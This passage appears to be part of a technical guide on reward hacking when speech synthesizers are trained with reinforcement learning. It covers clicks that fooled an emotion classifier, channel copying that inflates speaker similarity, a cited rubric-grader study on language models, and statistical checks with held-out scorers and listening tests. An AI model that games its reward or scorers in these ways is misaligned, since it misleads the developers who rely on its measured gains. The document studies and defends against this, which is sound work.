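Adding a reward for audio quality should discourage copied noise. In tests reported in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026), quality predictors scored the clean recording higher in 98% of comparisons with a copy that had noise 25 decibels below the speech, and in 86% of comparisons with a copy that lacked frequencies above 3 kHz, roughly like a telephone call.

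With a noisy reference, the similarity reward favors reproducing the noise and the quality reward favors leaving it out, so the outcome depends on their weights. Suppose that leaving out the kitchen noise lowers a rollout's cosine similarity by 0.04. TTS-1's reward halves differences in cosine, so the reward falls by 0.02, which a small gain in predicted quality offsets. FlowTTS-GRPO gives quality a weight of 0.4 and similarity a weight of 1, so offsetting a loss of one standard deviation in similarity requires a gain of 2.5 standard deviations in quality.

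Training on a quality reward can also make speech worse. Asonitis and colleagues trained a synthesizer for 300 steps on DNSMOS alone, a predictor developed to judge noise suppression. The DNSMOS score rose from 3.51 to 3.71, while the held-out UTMOS score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.41. Listeners' Elo ratings fell from 2098 to 2010, a difference within the margin of error. When they trained on another quality predictor, SCOREQ, UTMOS fell to 1.26 and the audio degenerated into padding. All these runs used one fixed reference voice, so they don't show what a quality reward does with noisy references.

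### Clicks that earned an emotion reward

The clearest published case of a synthesizer earning reward through unwanted sounds involves emotion, not speaker similarity. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DiffRO to train CosyVoice 2 to express five emotions in Mandarin, with an emotion classifier as the reward model. The synthesizer began to produce mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts in sounds such as *p* and *t*), which raised the classifier's score but made the speech less natural.

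Their solution, robust reward policy optimization (RRPO), keeps DiffRO but makes the classifier harder to fool. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 labeled recordings by one male speaker, with three changes to the training:

- The target probability is 0.92 for the correct emotion and 0.02 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. The reward is the negative of the classifier's loss on these targets, so the synthesizer gains nothing by pushing the classifier's confidence above 0.92.
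- Training mixes a segment of another recording into each example and divides the target between the two emotions according to the segment's length and energy. This should keep a brief sound from changing the prediction much.
- The classifier also trains on its own worst cases. An algorithm finds the small change to its internal features that most increases the loss, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway.

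Twenty native speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO, original classifier | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

RRPO had the highest ratings for both emotion and naturalness. Its 0.20 lead over ordinary DiffRO in naturalness is fairly convincing. DiffRO scored only 0.11 below supervised fine-tuning, which is within the margins of error. The paper also gives no count of clicks, so the evidence for them is mostly what the researchers heard.

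The retrained classifier was also more accurate on speech from other datasets. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on one Mandarin set and from 66.0% to 68.0% on an English set. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the three changes and how much from the extra labeled recordings. A more accurate classifier also isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

The main lesson for voice cloning is that training a synthesizer on gradients from a differentiable scorer can produce sounds that raise the score but spoil the speech. DMOSpeech backpropagates through a speaker encoder, so it is exposed to the same kind of failure. The experiment doesn't show that speaker encoders reward clicks, or that training with GRPO would produce them. A copied recording channel is harder to notice than a click because it matches the reference.

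The researchers suggest adapting their method to speaker identity but didn't test this. The natural adaptation would be to train the encoder on each speaker's voice with varied noise, rooms and compression. Many encoders already train on speech with added noise and echo and still respond to the channel, so this would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

### A cross-channel test

A developer can separate the voice from the channel by scoring the same outputs against different recordings. If the reference for target speaker A is a phone recording, the test also needs a studio recording of A and recordings of another speaker, B, on both channels. The easiest way to get matching channels is to start with clean recordings of both speakers and add the same noise, echo and compression to one recording of each.

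The cosines in this table are invented. They show two training runs that start from the same model and end with the same SIM.

| Output compared with | Before training | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, phone (the reference) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A, studio | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| A, reference after cleaning | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| B, phone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B, studio | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

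In run 1, the gain of 0.04 also appears against A's studio recording and the cleaned reference, while similarity to B stays the same, so the output has moved closer to A's voice. In run 2, the gain disappears when the channel changes, and the output has become more similar to a stranger recorded on the same phone, so the model has copied the channel.

Two differences summarize the result:

$$\text{voice}=s(A,\text{studio})-s(B,\text{studio}),\qquad \text{channel}=s(B,\text{phone})-s(B,\text{studio})$$

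Before training, the voice difference is 0.49 and the channel difference is 0.06. Run 1 raises only the voice difference, to 0.53, and Run 2 raises only the channel difference, to 0.12. The studio recording of B is a useful control because an output that drifts toward a generic voice could become more similar to B on both channels.

Real results will usually fall between these two runs, so the test needs many speakers. The developer should compare the same prompts before and after training and average the changes in cosine similarity. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 across speakers, 100 speakers give a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.02. Several people should take the role of B, and the recordings should be similar in length.

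The same change in cosine similarity may not mean the same thing when two recordings have matching channels as when they have mismatched ones. *Robust Speaker Recognition with Transformers Using wav2vec 2.0* (2022) deals with this by subtracting from each score the mean for that pair of channel types, such as phone with phone or phone with microphone, and dividing by the pair's standard deviation. A developer can estimate the means and standard deviations from real recordings and report gains in standard deviations.

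If no second recording of A exists, the cleaned reference is the best substitute. Cleaning can leave noise behind or damage the voice, so the change in the score against the cleaned reference during training is more informative than the score itself. When Jin and colleagues ran a denoiser on references protected by anti-cloning noise, the clones were still worse than those made from clean recordings. Ordinary background noise may be easier to remove, but the developer should listen to the cleaned files before using them.

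Listener ratings may also fail to distinguish a copied voice from a copied recording. The instructions to raters in *VoiceStar* (2025) list "recording condition" among the main factors in speaker similarity, alongside timbre, accent and speaking style, so a copied channel could raise the rating. Raters need to hear a recording of the speaker on another channel, with instructions to ignore sound quality and background noise.

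If the test reveals copying, the most direct remedy is to give the synthesizer the same reference but reward similarity to a different recording of the speaker, ideally from another session. Copying the reference's noise would then earn little reward. Subtracting session similarity from the reward, as Heo and colleagues do for verification, is riskier because the synthesizer could raise its reward by adding channel effects that differ from the reference's.

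## Checking the gains with other recognizers and speaker encoders

The cross-channel test keeps the speaker encoder and changes the recordings, but it is more common to keep the recordings and change the models that score them. The developer trains on one recognizer and one speaker encoder, then scores the outputs with others that weren't used in the reward or to choose the checkpoint. When the gain appears there too, researchers often conclude that the model didn't hack its reward. The check supports that conclusion for only some kinds of hacking.

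### What a second scorer can separate

Suppose, as before, that a score is the quality q that a listener would report plus an error. Two scorers may make some of the same mistakes, so the error needs two parts. The shared error c moves both scores in the same direction, and the error u belongs to one scorer alone:

$$s_{\text{train}}=q+c+u_{\text{train}},\qquad s_{\text{held}}=q+c+u_{\text{held}}$$

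Training can change every term. Subtracting the held-out gain from the training gain removes q and c:

$$\Delta s_{\text{train}}-\Delta s_{\text{held}}=\Delta u_{\text{train}}-\Delta u_{\text{held}}\approx\Delta u_{\text{train}}$$

The last step assumes that u_held stays about the same on average, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses the held-out score for training or picking checkpoints.

The gap between the two gains therefore estimates how much of the training gain is specific to the training scorer. The held-out gain is Δq + Δc, and we can't separate those terms using the two scores alone. Suppose the cloned voice improves by 0.03 in one run and the shared error stays the same. In a second run, the voice doesn't improve, but the model copies enough room noise to raise both encoders' cosine similarities by 0.03. If the training encoder's own error adds 0.01 in each run, both runs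 show a gain of 0.04 on the training encoder and 0.03 on the held-out one.

Adding more held-out scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two sizes of Whisper probably share more errors than Whisper and an unrelated recognizer do, so a gain confirmed within one model family is weaker evidence.

The subtraction also requires both scores to be on the same scale. Error rates nearly meet this condition, because every recognizer's errors are counts of words or characters. Cosines do not. One remedy is to divide each encoder's gain by the distance it puts between real speakers:

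$$g=\frac{\Delta s}{m_{\text{same}}-m_{\text{different}}}$$

m_same is the encoder's average cosine similarity for two real recordings of one person, and m_different is its average for recordings of two people. Suppose these are 0.75 and 0.15 for the training encoder and 0.70 and 0.30 for the held-out one. Gains of 0.03 on the training encoder and 0.02 on the held-out one are then both 5% of that encoder's gap between m_same and m_different, even though the raw gain is a third smaller on the held-out encoder.

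### FlowTTS-GRPO under two encoders

In the FlowTTS-GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues used ERes2Net to compute the speaker-similarity reward, then measured similarity with both ERes2Net and a WavLM-based encoder. They trained the flow-matching stage of CosyVoice 3.0 for 9,545 steps and F5-TTS for 1,289. The table gives their results on the *Seed-TTS* test.

| Model and test | Error rate (%) | SIM, ERes2Net (rewarded) | SIM, WavLM (held out) |
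|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3.0, Chinese | 1.20 → 1.26 | 0.830 → 0.859 | 0.777 → 0.804 |
| CosyVoice 3.0, English | 2.42 → 2.49 | 0.770 → 0.818 | 0.701 → 0.743 |
| CosyVoice 3.0, hard Chinese | 7.32 → 7.08 | 0.808 → 0.844 | 0.757 → 0.792 |
| F5-TTS, Chinese | 1.81 → 1.55 | 0.796 → 0.827 | 0.760 → 0.777 |
| F5-TTS, English | 1.88 → 1.73 | 0.753 → 0.790 | 0.677 → 0.705 |
| F5-TTS, hard Chinese | 9.00 → 7.86 | 0.759 → 0.791 | 0.730 → 0.741 |
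| Real recordings, Chinese | 1.26 | 0.775 | 0.755 |
| Real recordings, English | 2.14 | 0.742 | 0.734 |

Similarity rose under both encoders on every test. The error rates were not checked with separate recognizers, because Paraformer and Whisper-large-v3 were used for both the reward and the evaluation. CosyVoice 3.0's error rates hardly changed, since its language model determines the words. Its gains in similarity were almost the same when training started from a version whose language model had already been trained with rewards.

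The similarity gains also carried over to languages absent from the reward training. On a separate test in Japanese, Korean, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian, CosyVoice 3.0's held-out similarity rose by 0.030 to 0.046. However, its error rate also rose in six of the seven, with the largest increase in French, from 10.66% to 11.69%.

Wang and colleagues infer from the held-out gains that the model did not overfit to the reward model or "hack" it. Putting the gains on a common scale supports this inference for CosyVoice 3.0 in Chinese and weakens it elsewhere. Their comparison doesn't include average cosine similarities for pairs of different speakers, but it scores older synthesizers with both encoders, so the difference in similarity between the original CosyVoice and CosyVoice 3.0 can serve as a rough unit. In Chinese, that difference is 0.065 under ERes2Net and 0.057 under WavLM.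 In English, it is 0.091 under ERes2Net and 0.109 under WavLM.

| Model and language | Rewarded gain, share of the step | Held-out gain, share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3.0, Chinese | 45% | 47% |
| CosyVoice 3.0, English | 53% | 39% |
| F5-TTS, Chinese | 48% | 30% |
| F5-TTS, English | 41% | 26% |

By this measure, all of CosyVoice 3.0's gain in Chinese also appears with WavLM, as does about three quarters of its gain in English and a little over 60% of F5-TTS's gain in either language. Using CosyVoice 2 as the baseline instead changes these figures only slightly. So F5-TTS probably did learn something specific to ERes2Net, even though it trained for far fewer steps. Such a shortfall means that part of the reported gain wasn't a real improvement, but it doesn't mean that the speech got worse.

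The shared error is harder to rule out. Under both encoders, CosyVoice 3.0's Chinese output was closer to the reference recording than a second real recording of the speaker was, even before reward training. The whole Chinese gain is therefore above the human level, where further similarity may come from the clip's channel or delivery instead of the voice. The English result is more encouraging because similarity under WavLM started at 0.701, below the human level of 0.734, and about four fifths of the gain was below that level.

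The rise in predicted audio quality is some evidence that the model isn't copying noise. Scores from the version of DNSMOS used as a reward rose by 0.18 in Chinese and 0.23 in English, and scores from a version that Wang and colleagues didn't use as a reward rose by 0.10 and 0.05. But the two versions probably share many errors, and neither result rules out that the model copies a room's echo or a microphone's tone.

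### Reward weights and listeners' preferences

When Wang and colleagues raised the reward's weight on DNSMOS from 0.2 to 1.0, predicted quality rose faster and similarity rose more slowly. At 0.2, predicted quality only fluctuated around its starting value. They chose 0.4 because it improved similarity while keeping the gain in quality. When they stopped dividing each reward by its standard deviation, quality again rose faster and similarity more slowly, because the quality scores vary more.

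These comparisons show how to steer the rewards but not which setting gives the best speech, because the scores in all the curves come from the same models that supplied the training rewards. Most of the curves also use 200 utterances from the *Seed-TTS* test sets, and Wang and colleagues chose the CosyVoice 3.0 checkpoint by the recognizer's reward on those utterances. The effect on the Chinese and English results should be small, since the 200 utterances are about 6% of the two sets.

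The strongest evidence that the speech improved is a listening test. Ten native speakers per language listened to 30 samples, comparing the versions synthesized before and after reward training. For both synthesizers, in both languages, they preferred the trained version overall and for similarity of timbre. If everyone judged every sample, each comparison has 300 judgments, and the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if those judgments were independent. The true margin is wider because the same ten people judged the same 30 samples.

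If listeners prefer the trained version, the similarity gain is unlikely to be only an encoder error. Their preference doesn't rule out channel copying, because they may mistake similar recording conditions for a similar voice.

### RAWD-TTS under four scorers

In *RAWD-TTS*, Maslov and colleagues report training and held-out results for both the recognizer and the encoder. They started from OmniVoice, which generates speech by filling in masked tokens over many passes. The order in which it fills them in is partly random, so the probability of a finished utterance is hard to compute. Their method avoids needing it:

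1. The model generates eight rollouts for a prompt, and the scorers give each a reward of exp(−2.5·WER) + (1 + cos)/2.
2. The trainer hides a random share of each rollout's tokens, and the model predicts them from the rest.
3. As in GROW, the rollout's advantage multiplies the prediction loss.

The trainer repeats the second step with K different sets of hidden tokens before each update. Whisper-large-v3 and a WavLM-based encoder computed the rewards, while Qwen3-ASR and ERes2Net served as held-out scorers. Training used 8,000 Russian prompts, and the evaluation used 500 others.

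| Model | WER (%), Whisper (training) | WER (%), Qwen3-ASR (held out) | SIM, WavLM (training) | SIM, ERes2Net (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.18 | 4.38 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| Recognition reward only | 2.35 | 3.72 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Speaker reward only | 3.34 | 4.52 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Both rewards, selected checkpoint | 2.42 | 3.76 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| Both rewards, final checkpoint | 2.58 | 3.97 | 0.755 | 0.727 |
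| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 2.94 | 4.11 | 0.765 | 0.726 |

The rows for both rewards use K = 5, and those for a single reward use K = 3. At the selected checkpoint, WER fell by 24.0% when measured with the training recognizer and by 14.0% with the held-out one, Qwen3-ASR. In absolute terms the falls were 0.76 and 0.62 points, so about four fifths of the gain also appeared with the held-out recognizer. The percentages differ more because Qwen3-ASR found more errors to begin with, and some of them are probably its own mistakes, which better speech can't remove. At the final checkpoint, about two thirds of the gain appeared with the held-out recognizer, 0.41 points out of 0.60.

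In RAWD-TTS, rewarding recognition alone lowered similarity under both encoders, and rewarding similarity alone raised WER under both recognizers, so the trade-off isn't specific to the scorers used in training. It doesn't always occur, though, since GROW's similarity held steady when WER was the only reward. RAWD-TTS may differ because it has no penalty that keeps the policy near the original model.

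Raw gains in cosine similarity are also hard to compare. At the selected checkpoint, similarity rose by 0.015 under the training encoder and 0.020 under the held-out one. Taken literally, this would mean that the training encoder's own error fell during training. In the same evaluation, CosyVoice 3.0 scored 0.005 higher than the original OmniVoice under WavLM but 0.066 higher under ERes2Net. Rescaling the gains by the differences between these two synthesizers would give a very different result from using the differences between two versions of CosyVoice, so pairs of real recordings are a better basis for the scale.

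Supervised fine-tuning on the same 8,000 source recordings raised the WavLM cosine more than joint-reward training did at either checkpoint, but ERes2Net similarity was almost the same for all three models. The supervised model had a higher WER than both joint-reward checkpoints under both recognizers, so reward training mainly helped the model get the words right.

### Rising reward and selected checkpoints

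In the joint run with K = 3, both parts of the reward rose steadily on the training batches, but Whisper's WER on the test worsened from 2.41% after 1,300 updates to 2.82% after 2,000. Similarity rose from 0.736 to 0.743 over the same period.

Whisper supplied both the reward and the test WER, so this was found without a held-out recognizer. The test did use different prompts and sampling from training. Training drew tokens at random without guidance, while the test used guidance and always took the most probable token. A developer should therefore run the training scorers on held-out prompts, with the sampling settings that users will get, before looking for errors specific to a scorer.

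Some of the rise in WER may also be noise. In the recognition-only run, WER was 2.35% after 1,900 updates and 2.60% after 2,000. If 100 updates can change WER by 0.25 percentage points, many smaller differences between settings could be due to chance. With both rewards and 1,000 updates, for example, WER was 2.82%, 2.55% and 2.47% for K = 1, 3 and 5. Maslov and colleagues ran each setting once and warn that single runs don't establish that the differences are reliable.

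They selected checkpoints by reward on the same 500 prompts they used to report results. Picking the best of many noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. Held-out scorers only partly correct for this. If a checkpoint happened to read these particular sentences well, a second recognizer would also find fewer errors in them, but the checkpoint wouldn't do as well on new sentences. The final checkpoint involved no selection, so its 9% fall in held-out WER is a better estimate of the gain than the selected checkpoint's 14%. Choosing checkpoints on a separate set of prompts would have avoided the problem.

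Maslov and colleagues did not run a listening test. They state that automatic scores cannot show how the speech would sound to people or rule out that the model exploited its reward.

### Swapping the recognizer in the reward

Changing the recognizer in the reward while keeping the evaluation fixed measures scorer-specific error more cleanly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300 bps Communication Using Reinforcement Learning* with ClariCodec, a 300-bit-per-second speech codec. They trained its encoder with GRPO, using a reward that compares a recognizer's transcripts of the original and decoded speech.

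| Recognizer and error rate in the reward | WER (%) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 4.64 | 1.88 |
| Parakeet-TDT-CTC, words | 3.55 | 1.87 |
| wav2vec 2.0, words | 3.59 | 1.89 |
| Conformer-Transducer, words | 3.52 | 1.88 |
| Parakeet-TDT-CTC, characters | 3.58 | 1.89 |
| Phoneme recognizer, phonemes | 3.51 | 1.79 |

PESQ estimates how good the decoded speech sounds by comparing it with the original recording. The Conformer-Transducer computed the WER in every row and was also part of the reward in the fourth, so that row shows how little a developer gains by training on the evaluation recognizer. WER fell by 1.12 points with that recognizer in the reward, and by 1.09 and 1.05 points with the other two. Using the same recognizer for training and evaluation accounted for only about 3% to 6% of the gain, and even that could be chance.

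A synthesizer probably has more room to exploit a recognizer than a codec does. A codec has to reproduce an existing recording, and in these runs the decoder was frozen and an additional loss kept the output close to the original's spectrogram. The codec also started with many real errors, so it could raise its reward a lot by fixing them.

Training with the phoneme reward gave the lowest WER but the worst PESQ. UTMOS, which rates the decoded speech without comparing it to the original, rose from 4.12 to 4.20. Measuring WER with a different recognizer would not necessarily have revealed the fall in PESQ. In the main run, which used Parakeet in the reward, listeners' average rating rose from 3.98 to 4.06, based on 20 utterances with five ratings each. Listeners did not rate the phoneme version.

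### Counting the newly correct outputs

An average can hide exploitation if some outputs improve while others only become easier for the training recognizer, so individual gains need checking too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for language models trained on checklists, with one model grading each item. At every evaluation, the study took the items that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that a panel of other graders unanimously rejected. With a weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

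The same count would work for speech. Suppose the training recognizer found errors in 120 of 1,000 test utterances before reward training, and it now transcribes 70 of those perfectly. If two held-out recognizers both still find errors in 14 of the 70, the rejected share is 20%. Some of the rejections will be the held-out recognizers' mistakes, so a rise in the share from one checkpoint to the next is more informative than its level at any one checkpoint. The developer can also listen to the 14 utterances.

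### Which reports reuse their training scorers

A reader can apply the error model only if a report names its scorers, and some reports don't. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tenlai-TTS 2.0*, describe a Tencent synthesizer that predicts continuous speech features instead of tokens. Before reinforcement learning, they train it with gradients from a frozen recognition model. If the recognition model could also change, it might adapt to the synthesizer's errors.

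The reinforcement learning then rewards correct words, finished utterances, similarity to the reference and a matching speaking rate, and it penalizes abnormal length, silence and clipping. After 1,000 updates, English WER on the *Seed-TTS* test fell from 1.27% to 1.08%, and the error rate on hard Chinese sentences fell from 7.08% to 6.29%. The error rate on ordinary Chinese sentences rose slightly, from 0.74% to 0.77%. SIM rose from 0.744 to 0.766 in English, from 0.782 to 0.811 in ordinary Chinese and from 0.752 to 0.784 on the hard Chinese sentences.

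Paraformer and Whisper-large-v3 computed the error rates, but the report doesn't name the recognizer and speaker encoder used in the reward, or the encoder used to compute SIM. The gains may therefore have been measured with the same models that supplied the reward, or with different ones. The size of the gains doesn't show which, because FlowTTS-GRPO's Chinese similarity rose by nearly the same amount under both of its encoders.

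| Report | Recognizer in the evaluation | Speaker encoder in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (F5R-TTS), 2025 | Held out | Held out |
| Du and colleagues (CosyVoice 3), 2025 | Held out | No similarity reward |
| Liu and colleagues (GRPO for CosyVoice 2), 2025 | Held out in Chinese, training scorer elsewhere | No similarity reward |
| *DMOSpeech 2*, 2026 | Held out | Held out |
| Maslov and colleagues (RAWD-TTS), 2026 | Both | Both |
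| Wang and colleagues (FlowTTS-GRPO), 2026 | Training scorer | Both |
| Yang and colleagues (GROW), 2026 | Training scorer | Training scorer |
| Clark and colleagues (ZONOS3-Mini), 2026 | Training scorer, except in English | Training scorer |
| Gao and colleagues (Tenlai-TTS 2.0), 2026 | Reward recognizer not named | Neither encoder named |
| *AuK Technical Report*, 2026 | Reward recognizers not named | Reward encoder not named |

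Of these ten reports, only RAWD-TTS gives the training and held-out results needed to calculate the gap for both scores. Reports that give only held-out results estimate the gain fairly but don't show how much of the reward was illusory.

Reusing a benchmark's scorers as rewards also distorts comparisons between systems. The *Seed-TTS* test uses fixed scorers, so a developer who puts Paraformer, Whisper and a WavLM encoder in the reward is training on the benchmark's own measures. The results then appear in the same table as those of systems that never trained on these measures. The codec study suggests that the advantage may be small for WER, but F5-TTS's smaller held-out gains suggest that it could be larger for similarity.

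### Errors that the scorers share

A held-out scorer can reveal that a model has learned one recognizer's quirks or a pattern that only one encoder treats as part of the speaker's voice. It is less likely to reveal flat pitch, slow speech or copied channel characteristics, because these either don't affect most scorers' results or improve them.

The clearest demonstration comes from speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained an enhancement model using GRPO without a KL penalty, with a quality predictor's score as the reward. Averaged over three runs, the scores changed as follows.

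| Measure | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Quality predictor in the reward | +0.26 |
| NISQA, held-out predictor | +0.34 |
| UTMOS, held-out predictor | +0.02 |
| DNSMOS, held-out predictor | −0.08 |
| PESQ, compared with the clean original | −0.23 |
| Intelligibility index, compared with the clean original | −0.06 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio, compared with the clean original | −6.1 dB |

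WER and speaker similarity barely changed. A developer who checked the result with NISQA, UTMOS, a recognizer and a speaker encoder would have accepted it, although all three comparisons with the clean recording had worsened. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so how audible the damage is remains uncertain. Voice cloning is harder to check against a recording, because a new sentence has no correct one.

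Their other experiments suggest that one run isn't enough to judge a reward. They trained small networks to raise a predictor's score without improving the speech. Five networks that differed only in random seed succeeded on between 0% and 38% of utterances against the same predictor. The results also depended on the predictor. Manipulating the speech raised the NISQA score on 90% of utterances and the UTMOS score on 6%, so NISQA is a poor choice for confirming a gain.

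The usual checks can also miss slow speech. Asonitis and colleagues time-stretched clean clips and compared quality predictors' scores for the original and the slower copy. The original scored higher in only 57% of cases when the copy was 6% longer, and in 67% when it was 12% longer. WER didn't predict listeners' preferences between clips from four commercial synthesizers either, and Whisper transcribed 72% of those clips without an error.

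An experiment with Tenlai-TTS 2.0 shows how much timing can change while WER and SIM remain good. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of guidance, which affects sampling from the finished model and requires no further training. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered WER from 7.07% to 5.46% and SIM only from 0.764 to 0.752. However, the correlation between the speaking rates of the outputs and their references fell from 0.866 to 0.715, so the clones matched each speaker's pace less well. Even this correlation would miss a uniform slowdown, because making every output 10% longer leaves it unchanged.

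The monotone Korean voice that Shin and colleagues trained would probably have scored well with a second recognizer too. A second speaker encoder can give higher similarity scores to speech that copies the recording channel of the reference, as the first does.

The pitch-flattening test for rewards also works for held-out scorers. A developer can extend it by slowing good outputs by 10% or adding the reference recording's background noise, then checking whether the damaged versions score lower.

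## Listening tests and acoustic measurements before accepting a model

A trained synthesizer can improve under every recognizer and speaker encoder while listeners still prefer the original. The developer therefore needs a procedure for deciding which model to release, and should write it down before seeing any results:

1. Decide which checkpoint will go forward and which results would rule it out.
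2. Set aside a test set whose speakers and texts appear in neither the reward prompts nor the development prompts, and leave it alone until the checkpoint is final.
3. Generate the test set with the original and the trained model, and score both with the training and held-out scorers.
4. Measure pitch, speaking rate, pauses, endings and channel copying on the same outputs.
5. Run a blind listening test that pairs the two models' outputs.

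The checkpoint rule can be as simple as "the model after 2,000 updates" or "the best held-out score on the development prompts". Choosing the checkpoint after seeing the test results would bring back the selection bias in the RAWD-TTS evaluation. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and chance independently moves each one's measured WER by about 0.2 points, the lowest measured WER will be about 0.37 points below the average.

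The test set should include cases where training is most likely to make the speech worse, such as fast or expressive speakers, noisy reference recordings and texts with legitimate repetition. If the developer uses the results to change the reward and train again, the test set has become a development set, and the next model needs a new test set.

A bad acoustic measurement isn't always a reason to reject a model. A narrower pitch range could be an improvement if the model's pitch used to vary too much, so the developer should also measure real recordings of the same speakers. The measurements also help the developer choose which samples to play to listeners. If fast speakers have slowed down, the listening test needs to include enough of them to detect the change.

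### What to ask listeners

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for reviewers, warns that "naturalness" is underspecified because it depends on the context and the listener. Asking only which clip is better is even vaguer. One listener may vote for the cleaner recording and another for the livelier reading, and the total won't show that they were judging different things. It is better to ask separately how natural the speech is, how similar the voice is, and how suitable the delivery is.

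To judge naturalness, listeners can hear two clips and choose the one that sounds more like a person talking. To judge likeness, they also need to hear a recording of the target speaker made on another channel, as in the cross-channel test.

Raters need context to judge whether a reading is suitable. "The ferry leaves from the north pier at nine" should stress "north" if someone has just asked which pier, and "nine" if they asked when. Without the question, either reading is fine, and so is one with no particular stress. In *GSRM*, a Meta paper about a learned judge of speech, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) had raters score the strength of expression separately from its fit to the conversation. In those ratings, intonation and pacing, which WER doesn't measure, correlated most strongly with overall human-likeness, while mispronunciation had one of the weakest correlations.

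Short isolated sentences can also hide monotony, because a plain reading of one sentence is usually acceptable and the fault only becomes obvious when ten in a row have the same intonation. Listeners should therefore judge delivery on passages of perhaps 30 to 60 seconds, or on several replies from one conversation. Shorter material can reveal severe flattening, as it did for the listeners who rated Shin and colleagues' call-center voice, but it may not reveal a mild case.

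The two clips should be equally loud, because volume affects ratings. Their order should be random, and the developer should use the first output from each model instead of picking good ones. For *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) recruited 200 native speakers online, asked them to wear headphones and excluded those who failed attention checks. At $10 a person, the study cost about 17 cents for each of its 11,846 ratings, before any platform fees. Testing long passages costs more, but a listening test is still cheap compared with most training runs.

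### What 300 votes can establish

Suppose ten listeners each compare the same 30 pairs, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' test of FlowTTS-GRPO, and 180 of the 300 votes favor the trained model. For paired votes, Cooper and colleagues suggest methods such as a binomial test or a Clopper–Pearson interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval here is 54% to 66%, which looks like a clear win.

That calculation treats the votes as 300 independent pieces of evidence. But only ten people cast them, and if two of the ten happen to like slow speech, their taste affects 60 votes. In the same way, a sentence that the original model garbled can earn the trained model ten votes at once. With S sentences and L listeners, the variance of the overall preference is approximately

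$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_l^2}{L}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SL}$$

where σ_s is the spread in preference between sentences, σ_l is the spread between listeners, and σ_e² is the remaining variance of a single vote.

Take σ_s = 0.15 and σ_l = 0.10. A vote with a 60% chance of going one way has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.2075 for the last term. Then

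$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{0.0225}{30}+\frac{0.01}{10}+\frac{0.2075}{300}=0.00244$$

so the standard error is 4.9 points and the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%. The apparent win could be nearly a tie.

These spreads are invented but not exaggerated. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) analyzed 660 ratings of processed audio and found that differences between prompts and between participants made up 40% of the variance, compared with 14% in this example. Pairing the clips removes some of that variance, because a harsh rater is harsh on both, but it doesn't remove a rater's preference for one model. *Audio Turing Test* (2025), a study of Chinese synthesizers, estimated a standard deviation of 0.234 for raters' general tendency to score high or low and 0.108 for their preferences for particular models, on a scale where one leading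 system averaged 0.387.

Spreading the same 300 votes over more listeners and sentences narrows the interval a lot. If 60 listeners judge five pairs each, and the test has 60 sentences instead of 30, the interval is about 53% to 67%.

In practice the developer doesn't know the spreads and can estimate the interval by resampling. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes a suitable method, the two-way or "pigeonhole" bootstrap. Each round draws listeners at random with replacement, and separately draws sentences the same way. If listener p comes up U_p times and sentence i comes up V_i times, their vote gets the weight

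$$W_{pi}=U_p V_i$$

If a listener is drawn twice and a sentence three times, that listener's vote on that sentence counts six times. If a listener isn't drawn, their votes are left out. The developer computes the weighted preference, repeats the draw a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual votes would again give the misleading interval of 54% to 66%. Resampling only the sentences would give about 53% to 67%, because every round keeps the same ten listeners and so their tastes never vary. Resampling both listeners and sentences gives about 48% to 72%. This is somewhat too wide, because the method counts the noise in single votes nearly three times, but that is safer than too narrow an interval when deciding whether to release a model.

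A result near 50% doesn't show that two models are equally good, as Cooper and colleagues also warn. To rule out harm, a developer needs to set a limit, such as requiring the whole interval to lie above 45%. An even split of 300 votes from 60 listeners has an interval of 43% to 57%, which fails. With 1,200 votes from 120 listeners on 120 sentences, and the same spreads, the interval narrows to 46% to 54%, which passes.

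### Half a point of word error rate

Word errors cluster too. Suppose the test has 500 prompts of ten words each, and WER falls from 3.0% to 2.5%, or from 150 wrong words to 125. The total could break down like this:

| Change in the sentence | Sentences | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| One error fewer | 40 | −40 |
| One error more | 25 | +25 |
| Five errors fewer | 4 | −20 |
| Five errors more | 2 | +10 |
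| No change | 429 | 0 |

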